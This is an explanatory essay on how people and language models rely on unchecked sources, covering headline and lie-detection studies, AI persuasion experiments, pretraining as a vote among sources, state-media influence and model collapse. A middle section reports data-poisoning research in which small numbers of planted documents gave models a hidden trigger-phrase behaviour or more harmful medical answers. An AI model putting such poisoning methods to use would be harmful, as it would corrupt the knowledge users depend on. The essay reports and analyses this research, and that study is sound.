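The first step is about claims that the knower has not checked, whereas the objection to machines is about claims that nobody competent has checked. Hardwig's physicists relied on each other's work, but a competent person had done each part. Examiners, editors and drug regulators vetted much of what a doctor learned, while nobody vetted most of the blogs and forums in a pretraining collection. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that people also rely heavily on claims nobody competent has checked. They clearly do so to some extent, since doctors rely on patients' accounts of their own drinking and on anecdotes from colleagues. But such claims may make up a smaller share of what people rely on than of what a model relies on, and the four steps do not settle whether they do.

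People can also check testimony and hold its sources accountable, which a model in pretraining cannot do. A doctor who doubts a patient's story can ask another question, examine the patient or order a blood test. A colleague who keeps passing on bad information loses standing, and that prospect makes colleagues more careful about what they say. A model cannot question a forum post during pretraining, and the person who wrote the post had no reason to worry about misleading it. Retrieval partly closes this gap by letting a model search the web for a second source.

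These advantages help only the people who use them. Someone reading a web page late at night can't question its author either, and seldom looks for a second source. The value of these advantages therefore depends on what people do in practice, which psychologists have studied at length.

### Headlines

Pfänder and Altay pooled 303 results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. In a typical experiment, people rated the accuracy of some true headlines and some that fact-checkers had found false. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), the unweighted average was 0.60 for true headlines and 0.36 for false ones. After weighting for study size, the gap was 1.12 standard deviations, which is large, and true headlines were rated as more accurate in 298 of the 303 results. People can tell true headlines from false ones, at least when a researcher asks them to judge accuracy.

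Response bias was much smaller. Participants fell 0.40 short of a perfect rating on true news and 0.36 short on false news, so they were slightly too sceptical. In the weighted analysis this bias was 0.32 standard deviations, but it varied with the rating scale, from 0.51 in studies with a four-point scale to close to zero in those with a seven-point scale. Politics affected response bias more than discernment. Participants told true news from false about equally well whether or not it suited their side, but they rated both true and false news as less accurate when it favoured their opponents.

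The choice of headlines probably makes people look better at judging news than they are. Most of the researchers took their false headlines from fact-checking sites such as Snopes, and stories that get fact-checked may be easier to recognise as false than most doubtful news. Three of the articles instead used headlines collected automatically from news outlets as they were published. Their 10,170 participants, all in the United States, showed less discernment and leaned towards believing the headlines. Outside such experiments nobody asks readers to rate accuracy, so they may pay less attention to it. Pfänder and Altay point out, however, that many people protect themselves by avoiding outlets they distrust.

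The Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?* describes a pooled analysis of 31 American studies in which education made no significant difference to how well people told true news from false. Older people and more analytical thinkers did better than others.

### Strangers who may be lying

People can compare a headline with other news, but they usually have nothing to compare with a stranger's account of his own weekend. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 research reports in which 24,483 people judged whether speakers were lying. The judges had no training or equipment, had never met the speakers, and saw or heard each one only briefly. They were right 54% of the time, while guessing would usually have been right half the time. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

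In other words, the judges believed 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies, a discernment of 8 points. Each of the two imaginary readers in the first section had a discernment of 40. On the signal detection measure of ability, the judges score about 0.2, compared with 1.05 for Reader A. Bond and DePaulo caution that, relative to how much judges differ from one another, the advantage over guessing is about average in size for an effect in social psychology. It would still be of little use to anyone deciding whether a particular person was lying.

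The judges tended to believe statements, which is sensible when most statements are true. In experiments, usually half the statements are lies. If only one statement in twenty were a lie and the judges' rates of doubting truths and lies stayed the same, about 94% of the statements they doubted would be true.

Seeing the speaker's face did not help much. People judged lies they could hear more accurately than lies they could only see, and speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked more deceptive. Yet American courts tell jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand". According to *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), people strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). Anyone who relies on that impression will tend to doubt a nervous but honest witness and trust a fluent liar, and presumably also a chatbot that is fluent but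 wrong.

Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the speaker and the judge already knew each other. Outside the laboratory, people can also wait, compare accounts or look for evidence such as a receipt. Bond and DePaulo's result shows how badly people vet a claim from the speaker's manner alone, but it doesn't show that most lies succeed.

### Claims people have heard before

People also tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the usual experiment, participants read a set of statements, often rating how interesting each one is, and then judge the truth of a second set that mixes the old statements with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies with weak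 or negative results seem to be missing from the literature. After correcting for this, the review estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, which is small but hard to dismiss.

The usual explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is fluency. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Paying participants to be accurate does not remove the effect. Asking them to judge whether each statement is true when they first see it can reduce the effect. In one comparison, the label "false" eliminated it, while "disputed" had little impact.

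In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) asked 296 American participants to rate conspiracy theories and false trivia from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). One conspiracy theory was that vaccines contain tiny devices for mind control. A single repetition raised the average rating of conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91, and of trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. Both averages stayed on the disbelieving side of the scale, though the experiment does not show what effect a hundred repetitions would have.

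In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised people's belief even in statements that contradicted what they knew. They explained this with a model in which fluency comes first, so people call a statement true without consulting their memory if it feels familiar enough.

Suppose K is the chance that someone retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that fluency makes a statement pass as true, and G the chance of guessing "true" when neither settles the matter. The two possible orders give different chances of accepting a false statement:

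- Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]
- Fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

For a falsehood that nearly everyone can recognise, K might be 0.9 and G 0.5. If repetition then raises F from 0.1 to 0.2, acceptance rises only from 5.5% to 6% when knowledge comes first, but from 14.5% to 24% when fluency does. Well-known falsehoods are therefore best for telling the two models apart.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges the fluency-first model. The researchers reanalysed seven earlier data sets and found that neither model did clearly better once they had repaired the knowledge-first model. In a new experiment, 198 people judged truths, plausible falsehoods and obvious falsehoods. Repetition increased belief least for obvious falsehoods (0.17 standard deviations, against 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for truths), and only the knowledge-first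 model fitted the results. In a second experiment, with 126 students, a helpful hint before each statement made answers more accurate but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, though this time neither model fitted well.

Knowledge therefore seems to protect people partly, and more so when a claim is absurd, but repetition made even obvious falsehoods slightly more believable. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports the same effect on a contested subject. An expert who repeatedly encounters a false claim in her field is less susceptible than a layperson, but not immune. The next section considers a similar worry about repeated falsehoods in a model's training text.

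### Text written by machines

All these experiments used human speakers or mostly human text. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on JudgeGPT, a website that shows short news texts. Participants used one slider to rate whether a person or a machine had written the text and another to rate whether the news was legitimate or fake. Six models wrote the machine texts, the newest being GPT-4o from 2024. Average authorship ratings were almost the same for human and machine texts, and Loth and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell the two apart.

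The conclusion is plausible, but this study is weak evidence for it. About 98% of the texts came from machines. If the judgements followed the same proportions, only about 46 of them concerned human writing, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The totals also work out to about two judgements per person, yet Loth and colleagues report that each participant judged between 5 and 87 texts. This inconsistency makes it hard to rely on their finding that accuracy declined after about 30 texts.

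Even a solid result would not show that machines had misled anyone. Someone who cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote a story may still judge well whether it is true, because either can write true or false ones. Loth and colleagues measured the two judgements separately for this reason, but they do not report how much more legitimate people found the real news than the fake.

### Persuaded or deceived

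*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger experiments on whether machines can change people's minds. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or one of several recent models. A comparison group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

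| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed the AI by about 4 points.

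The AI's lead seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

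Someone is deceived only if they come to believe something false, so people can be persuaded without being deceived. A doctor who talks a reluctant patient into taking a useful drug, for example, leaves him better off. Most policy proposals are neither true nor false, so a shift in agreement is not in itself a mistake. In another of the experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, but giving was not a mistake either.

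Hackenburg and colleagues also ran an automated fact-check on the conversations, which gives more direct evidence about deception. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned as much, and were persuaded about as much, when claims were inaccurate as when they were accurate. These are correlations, and some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders. Still, participants seem to have had very little ability to spot the false claims.

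This helps the parity argument, since it suggests that people absorb unchecked claims about as uncritically as critics say machines do. It should also worry anyone who plans to rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. (How far people trust machine advice comes later.)

### More stubborn than gullible

Some researchers think that findings like these misrepresent human judgement. In "Epistemic Vigilance" (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues argue from evolution that people must have ways of filtering what they hear. Speakers often gain by misleading their listeners. If listening had usually harmed listeners, they would have stopped, and communication would have died out.

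Sperber and colleagues describe two kinds of filter that people apply to what they are told. People judge the source by whether the speaker seems competent and well-meaning, and the content by whether it fits what they already believe. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking down a busy street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but still pay some attention. The filters appear early. By about the age of four, children prefer to learn from someone who has named familiar objects correctly over someone who has named them wrongly.

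This view conflicts with experiments that Daniel Gilbert and colleagues published in 1990. They taught people invented facts about foreign words, marked each one as true or false, and sometimes interrupted them. Interrupted participants later remembered many of the false statements as true, but seldom remembered true ones as false. Gilbert took this as a sign that understanding a claim means believing it at first, and that rejecting it takes extra effort. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants knew nothing about the words and had no reason to care, so they had no basis for filtering the statements.

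Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, developed the case in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people who are distracted or out of their depth usually fall back on what they already thought, which makes them harder to persuade. Much of his evidence comes from failures of mass persuasion. Nazi radio propaganda increased hostility to Jews mainly in places where it was already common, and seems to have backfired elsewhere. American election campaigns change very few votes.

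Mercier accepts that many people hold false beliefs, but thinks most of these beliefs have little effect on what they do. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was holding children captive. One man turned up with a rifle. Nearly everyone else who believed the rumour did nothing, or at most left the restaurant a bad review, which is not how people behave when convinced that children are in danger nearby. When false beliefs and behaviour do go together, Mercier often argues that people were already inclined to act that way and adopted the belief to justify it. He suggests, for example, that people who already dislike vaccines look for claims that justify refusing them.

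Mercier's last argument makes his position hard to test. Ognyanova and colleagues (2021) found that people who accepted even one false claim about vaccines were nearly twice as likely to be unvaccinated against COVID-19. The false claim may have put them off, or, as Mercier could argue, they may have been looking for an excuse. A survey taken at one time cannot show which explanation is right. The evolutionary argument is also limited, because our ancestors mostly listened to people they knew and would meet again. A preprint by an unknown author offers few of the clues they used to judge whom to trust.

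Stubbornness doesn't make people accurate either. Checking new claims against old beliefs works well only if the old beliefs are mostly true. Someone convinced that fluoride causes cancer will use the same check to reject evidence that it doesn't.

### Which findings fit which view

Mercier's view better explains how people treat political news. They doubt stories that favour the other side, and do not believe just anything that favours their own. His view also fits the small effect of repetition on belief in conspiracy theories, which participants still disbelieved. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Even straight after talking to the AI, 52% of those who had opposed a policy still did not support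 it.

The lie detection results are harder for Mercier to explain, because people believed 53% of the lies that strangers told them. He can reply that people lack the information they normally use when they meet a stranger only briefly. He can say the same of participants who failed to notice the AI's false claims, since few of them could have known the relevant statistics. That is a fair defence of human nature, but it concedes that people can be misled in practice, because they consult strangers, websites and chatbots mainly about things they do not know. The headlines collected automatically from news outlets are harder still for him to explain, since people leaned towards believing them despite having plenty of experience with news.

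The two views differ less than they seem to. People resist a claim when it conflicts with their beliefs or comes from a source they distrust, and otherwise accept it fairly easily. The patient with sore eyes has no opinion about bixonimania and no reason to distrust the preprints, so stubbornness will not protect him from believing them.

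## What learning from unchecked text does to a model

A language model starts pretraining with no beliefs that could protect it from a false document. Whether it can still become more accurate than its sources depends on whether the comparison is with a typical source, the best one, or all of them combined. A model can beat a typical source fairly easily and can sometimes beat the best one, but it has much more trouble with an error that most of its sources share.

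### How prediction handles disagreement

Pretraining adjusts a model to make the actual next token in a document more probable, whether or not the document is true. When documents disagree, the model predicts best by giving each answer a probability that matches how often it follows text of that kind.

The words "of that kind" matter, because a model learns who tends to make a claim as well as how common the claim is. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, express the ideal prediction as a weighted average over sources:

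P(answer | prompt) = sum over all sources of P(source | prompt) × P(answer | source, prompt)

Suppose that 60% of the pages on a dental question come from bloggers, 90% of whom give a false answer, and 40% come from dentists, 10% of whom do. A model that has learned these frequencies gives the false answer a probability of 58% after a prompt with no clue to who is writing. The same model gives it a probability of 14% after a prompt that reads like a dental journal, if 95% of such text comes from dentists.

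This may partly explain why Jia and colleagues got three times as many false answers when their question assumed a medical myth was true. Most people who write that way believe the myth, so the wording makes a believer's answer more likely.

The developer also controls how the system picks an answer from these probabilities, using a setting called temperature (T). It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example without clues, the system gives the false answer 58% of the time at T = 1 and 96% of the time at T = 0.1, because a low temperature increases the leading answer's advantage. With the journal-style prompt, the false answer practically disappears. A low temperature therefore works much like a majority vote among the sources that the prompt favours.

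### Eleven sources

A majority vote can be much more reliable than the individual voters. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics for juries in 1785, and it also applies to web pages that answer a yes-or-no question. With eleven independent sources, the majority is right when at least six are, and the binomial formula gives the probability of that.

| Sources | Each one right | Majority right |
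|---|---|---|
| 11 independent | 60% | 75% |
| 11, of which six copy one original | 60% | 60% |
| 11 independent | 40% | 25% |
| 101 independent | 60% | 98% |
| 101 independent | 40% | 2% |

Pooling sources helps correct errors scattered among them but reinforces errors they share. If six of eleven sources copy the same original, they always form a majority, and the other five have no effect on the result. When most sources are wrong, a larger collection makes the wrong answer more certain. In Dolma, the training collection that Jia and colleagues searched, a simple vote would reject the supposed link between vaccines and autism but accept the one between fluoride and cancer.

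Wrong sources do less harm when a question has many possible answers. If a hundred people name the capital of an obscure province and only twenty are right, the other eighty may scatter their guesses over dozens of towns, which leaves the right answer with the most votes. So the share of sources that are wrong matters less than whether they give the same wrong answer, which is what makes myths dangerous.

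For the same reason, agreement among several chatbots may be little better evidence than one chatbot's answer. Tanise Pagnan Ceron, writing for Bocconi University, describes a friend who planned to ask ChatGPT about his old dog's diet and then compare the answer with Claude's or DeepSeek's. She warns that if one is wrong, the others probably are too, because their makers all collect as much of the same web as they can.

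### Models that outperform the people they imitate

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested in *Transcendence* whether a model can outperform every source it imitates. They proved that it cannot at a sampling temperature of 1 if every source is equally likely to have written on every question, because the model then performs exactly as well as the average source. At a low temperature, the model can beat the best source if the sources make different mistakes.

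They then trained small models on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The models received only each game's moves and result, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above any player whose games they had seen. The third did no better than the best players in its training data.

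Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to how weaker players lose. Someone rated 1000 often plays sensibly and then blunders, and different players blunder in different positions, so the most common move is usually sound. The gain came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. In the positions common enough to compare, stronger players' moves varied less, so the third model would have had fewer scattered errors to remove. That explanation fits the theory, though three models are a small sample. Zhang and colleagues also point out that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

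A model can also learn facts correctly from sources that are usually wrong, if their errors are random. Abreu and colleagues took a network of facts and replaced its names with invented ones so that no model could already know the facts. They then simulated sources that each got a fixed share of the facts right and made random errors on the rest, and trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on what these sources wrote. With 100 sources that were each right only 20% of the time, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

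Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real misconceptions are seldom random. They argue that a model can still succeed if people write mainly about what they know, because the model then learns to give the lawyer's answer to a legal question. They prove that a model learning from two sources can outperform both only if each source tends to write more often about the questions it answers better than the other. In a simulation of this kind, the model came close to perfect accuracy even though each source knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. It is unclear whether the simulated sources shared any misconceptions, so the result may be less relevant to popular myths than the theory is.

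The condition probably holds for most of law and chemistry, where laypeople rarely write at length. It seems much less likely to hold for health scares. A shop that sells water filters has a good reason to keep writing that fluoride causes cancer, while dentists have little reason to keep rebutting the claim.

Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that could be answered only by combining a fact from one source with a fact from another. A larger model, with 1 billion parameters, got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. Combining facts is therefore harder than correcting errors by majority vote, but it can let a model reach true conclusions that none of its sources contained.

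### How developers change the vote

Developers filter out some pages and repeat others, so pages do not all influence the model equally. They then train the model further on material that a person or an automated system has checked.

Filters tend to select for quality of writing and usefulness, which only partly overlap with truth. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Guilherme Penedo and colleagues had a language model rate web pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings and used it to keep 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. A small model trained on the selected pages scored 37% on a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects and 57% on school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for one trained on unselected pages. The filter improved these scores without checking any facts, so a clear, well-organised article about an invented disease might still pass it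 easily.

Removing duplicates addresses the copying problem directly. Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) that models trained without near-duplicate text reproduced memorized passages about ten times less often. But these methods look for shared wording, so six articles that retell one press release in different words are still counted separately.

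Developers can give trusted sources more weight by repeating them more often in training. In training GPT-3, described in 2020, OpenAI used Wikipedia 3.4 times over on average but less than half of its filtered web pages even once, so a Wikipedia page counted almost eight times as much as an ordinary web page. If 61 of 100 documents about fluoride are wrong, as in Dolma, and just five of the 39 correct ones come from sources that count eight times, the correct documents outweigh the wrong ones by 74 to 61. A little vetted text can therefore outweigh a lot of unvetted text, if the developer trusts the right sources.

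Post-training works differently, since a few thousand checked answers cannot correct billions of pages one by one. Part of its effect may come from changing whose answers the model imitates. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Nitish Joshi and colleagues found that training a model on true answers about some topics also made it more truthful about others. They suggest that the model learns during pretraining to group writers into more and less truthful kinds, and that the extra training moves it towards the more truthful kind. In terms of the formula above, the extra training changes the weights on the sources but not what each source says. If so, it will help little where even careful writers are wrong.

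Some checks do not depend on what anyone has written. A program can run a piece of computer code or verify a sum, and a model rewarded for passing such checks can learn methods that most web pages get wrong. The clearest example is AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned only from games against itself, scored by the rules, and came to play far better than any person. In mathematics and programming, a model can therefore be better than its sources. Medicine has no equivalent program, because finding out whether a drug works takes a trial. Post-training for medical questions relies heavily on human raters, who may share the misconception they are supposed to remove.

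### Popular misconceptions

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans designed *TruthfulQA* (2021) to test whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its 817 questions include whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models usually did worse than smaller ones from the same family, as you would expect if they had learned popular beliefs more thoroughly. But Lin and colleagues had dropped many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly in early tests, so the results exaggerate how often it erred on ordinary questions.

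Greater size had not overcome the misconceptions in the training text, but post-training on selected answers soon reduced the problem. In 2022 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings gave answers that were both truthful and informative about twice as often as the original. In its GPT-4 technical report the following year, OpenAI said that the model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA after pretraining, and that most of the improvement came with post-training.

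TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Its questions and answers have been on the web since 2021, so a high score may only show that they were in a model's training data. In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules could be used to score almost 80% on the multiple-choice version without reading the questions.

More recent evidence comes from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, an experiment with NewsGuard. They wrote 30 questions around false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. Asked in English why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot corrected the question. On average the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They also failed to challenge a falsehood less often than pages of ordinary search results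 did. This is a great improvement on chatbots that simply repeat the premise, but the chatbots could search the web and many of the stories were probably too new to be in their training data. The result reflects the whole system more than what pretraining left in the model. (How models treat false pages they find in a search comes in the next section.)

### A small amount of planted text

Misconceptions get into training data by accident, but someone could also put falsehoods there on purpose. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated this with The Pile, a public training collection. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. In a collection of 100 billion tokens, that would be a million tokens, or roughly ten books. The resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical statements. They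 still did as well as clean models on the standard tests, so a hospital that chose a model by its test scores would not have noticed the difference.

The effect was modest. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers and notes that Alber and colleagues used prompts designed to bring out such answers. No doctor or patient acted on them, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would have made a worse decision. The study also tested a way to catch harmful answers from models trained on unchecked text. Comparing the answers with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases, caught 91.9% of the harmful ones, and about four in five of the flagged answers were in fact harmful.

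The percentage of training text that has been planted may be the wrong measure of the danger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, which should have diluted the planted documents, but 250 of them were enough to produce the intended behaviour in models of every size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. A hundred documents were not enough in any of the models.

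The models learned to write gibberish when a particular phrase appeared and to write normally otherwise. This behaviour is harmless and far from a realistic decision. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, took part in the study and cautions that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, which earlier researchers had found harder to produce. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

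The result seems most relevant to subjects that hardly anyone has written about, and it doesn't prove that 250 web pages can teach a model any false claim. Presumably almost nothing else in the training data followed that phrase, so little or nothing contradicted the planted documents. By contrast, Dolma alone already holds so many documents on both sides of the supposed link between vaccines and autism that another 250 would barely shift the balance. Bixonimania was one of the little-covered subjects, since there were no pages about it before Osmanovic Thunström's team invented the word.

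*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that manipulated material that medical tools encounter in use is often a more pressing risk than corrupted training data.

### The same question in two languages

Governments can fill the web with their own account of events without trying to influence any model. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, July 2026) presents the most thorough evidence so far that such material affects what commercial chatbots say. It reports six studies, five of them about China.

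They began by searching CulturaX, a public training dataset, for Chinese documents that shared long stretches of wording with news that the state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a filter that blocked official sites would have missed most of them. As in the eleven-source example, but on a far larger scale, copies of one original can look like independent sources.

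Waight and colleagues then tested whether such text changes a model. They further trained Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model that had seen little Chinese, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the state, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a smaller effect, and ordinary Chinese web text had the smallest. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

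Nobody outside the companies can repeat this experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect signs. When given the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated news, commercial models completed 3% to almost 10% of them word for word, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and translated the answers into one language. Nine research assistants then judged which answer in each pair was more favourable to China's government. They chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China.

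A model that answers with a weighted average over its sources should answer differently in different languages. A question in Chinese gives more weight to Chinese writers, and censorship has removed many of the critical ones. People who ask in Chinese therefore get an answer drawn from more tightly controlled sources than people who ask in English, and the wording gives no sign of this.

Another possible explanation for the difference is that people may write more warmly about their own country, even where the press is free. To test this, Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. Where the press was freest, the two were about equally favourable, or the English answers slightly more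 so. This makes national pride a less likely explanation, but the finding is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive on its own.

The measure also does not show how much more favourable one answer is than another, or which is more accurate, and English-language writing about China has its own biases. The autocracy example suggests that some of the differences are serious, but the study did not count false statements.

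This harm is the closest to ordinary use of those in this section. The pattern also appeared with questions real users had asked ChatGPT and Chinese question-and-answer sites, and Waight and colleagues report that it persisted in the newest models at the time of publication. They did not measure what readers came to believe or did as a result. The mechanism can also spread good information. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, they found signs that public health agencies influence models in the same way. A model trained on repeated official statements will reflect them whether or not they are sound, and a person who grows up with them will do the same to some extent.

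### Models trained on the output of models

Language models write a growing share of the text on the web, and future models will train on it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the output of the one before. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

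When each model learns from the output of the one before, rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions an unusual side effect of a drug. A sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of not mentioning it, and a model trained only on that sample cannot pass it on to the next model. Common claims survive every round, so the process removes the unusual cases that a good doctor most needs to remember.

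The experiment assumed that each generation's output replaced nearly everything before it, but people seldom delete old web pages when they add new ones. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues examined this more realistic case in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In a simple statistical model that they could solve exactly, the error due to noise grew in proportion to the number of generations when new data replaced the old each time. Keeping all the earlier data alongside the new limited that error to about 1.64 times its original size. Experiments with small language models gave similar results, so a general collapse seems unlikely as long as developers keep the older human text.

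A more plausible worry is that models will repeat particular errors. If a chatbot describes bixonimania and users paste the answer into blogs, the next collection will contain several new pages on the disease, all based on the same two preprints. The pages would look like independent support, and removing duplicates would not catch them because a model words its answer differently each time. Neither group of researchers tested this or measured the effect on anyone's decisions. Machine-written text doesn't cause this problem when something outside the model has checked it, so developers can safely train on a model's own solutions to mathematical problems once a program has confirmed the answers.

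## How models and people treat unreliable sources

A chatbot that searches the web can read pages published after its training ended. It can then base its answer on the page or on what it learned in training, and the two may conflict. A doctor who looks up bixonimania and finds a preprint is in a similar position, because the preprint may conflict with her years of medical training.

Bayes' rule determines how much a page should change a reader's confidence in an answer, given how sure she was and how reliable the page is. Suppose she is 90% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, which is odds of 9 to 1, and then finds a page with the answer no. If pages of that kind are right 80% of the time, they are right four times as often as they are wrong, so her odds should fall to 9 to 4 and her confidence to 69%. A second, equally reliable page with the same answer should lower her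 confidence to 36%, but only if its author worked independently. If the second page copies the first, it adds no evidence, and her confidence should stay at 69%.

### A page against what the model has learned

A retrieval system adds the pages it finds to the prompt, and the model predicts its answer from all of that text. It doesn't have to compare a page with a stored fact as a separate step. Because the model has learned to reuse relevant material from its prompt, the page's answer becomes more likely. The model's training may favor a different answer, and the stronger influence usually determines which one it gives. Models that reason in writing before they answer can compare the two answers explicitly, but the same influences also affect that reasoning.

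In *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou measured how models weigh a document against their own prior answers. They gave six leading models of the time more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, each with a document in which they had altered the answer, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. When a model's own answer was correct, it still adopted the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time. This happened less often when the altered answer was further from the truth and when the model had been more confident to begin with. Both effects are in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but the models still relied on the documents far too much. Developers have a reason to build in some of that reliance, because a hospital that gives a model its own dosing protocol wants the model to follow it even if most web pages recommend something else.

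A model trained before 2024 had learned nothing about bixonimania, so nothing in its training favoured a different answer. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein found that models relied heavily on how closely a page matched the question and largely ignored features that people consider important, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. This made the problem worse, because a preprint about an invented disease is about as relevant as a page can be to a question about that disease. Checking for references and a neutral tone would not have helped much either, since anyone who fakes a preprint can include both.

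### Who made the claim, and how often it appears

To isolate the effect of the source, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used invented people, buildings and companies that no model could have learned about. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual. Thirteen open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, chose between the two answers for 7,440 such pairs, with the tables in both orders. The measure of preference was a subtraction:

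Preference = P(answer | sources named) − P(answer | no sources named)

This removes any leaning towards the answer itself, so only the effect of naming the sources remains.

The models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second and individuals last, and 11 of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They preferred any named source to none. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, although follower counts are a poor guide almost everywhere. A person's academic title, age or gender made little difference. It is sensible to trust the civil registry over a stranger on social media for a date of birth, but the same ranking would do harm on the political questions that Waight and colleagues studied, where the government is the source of the slanted text.

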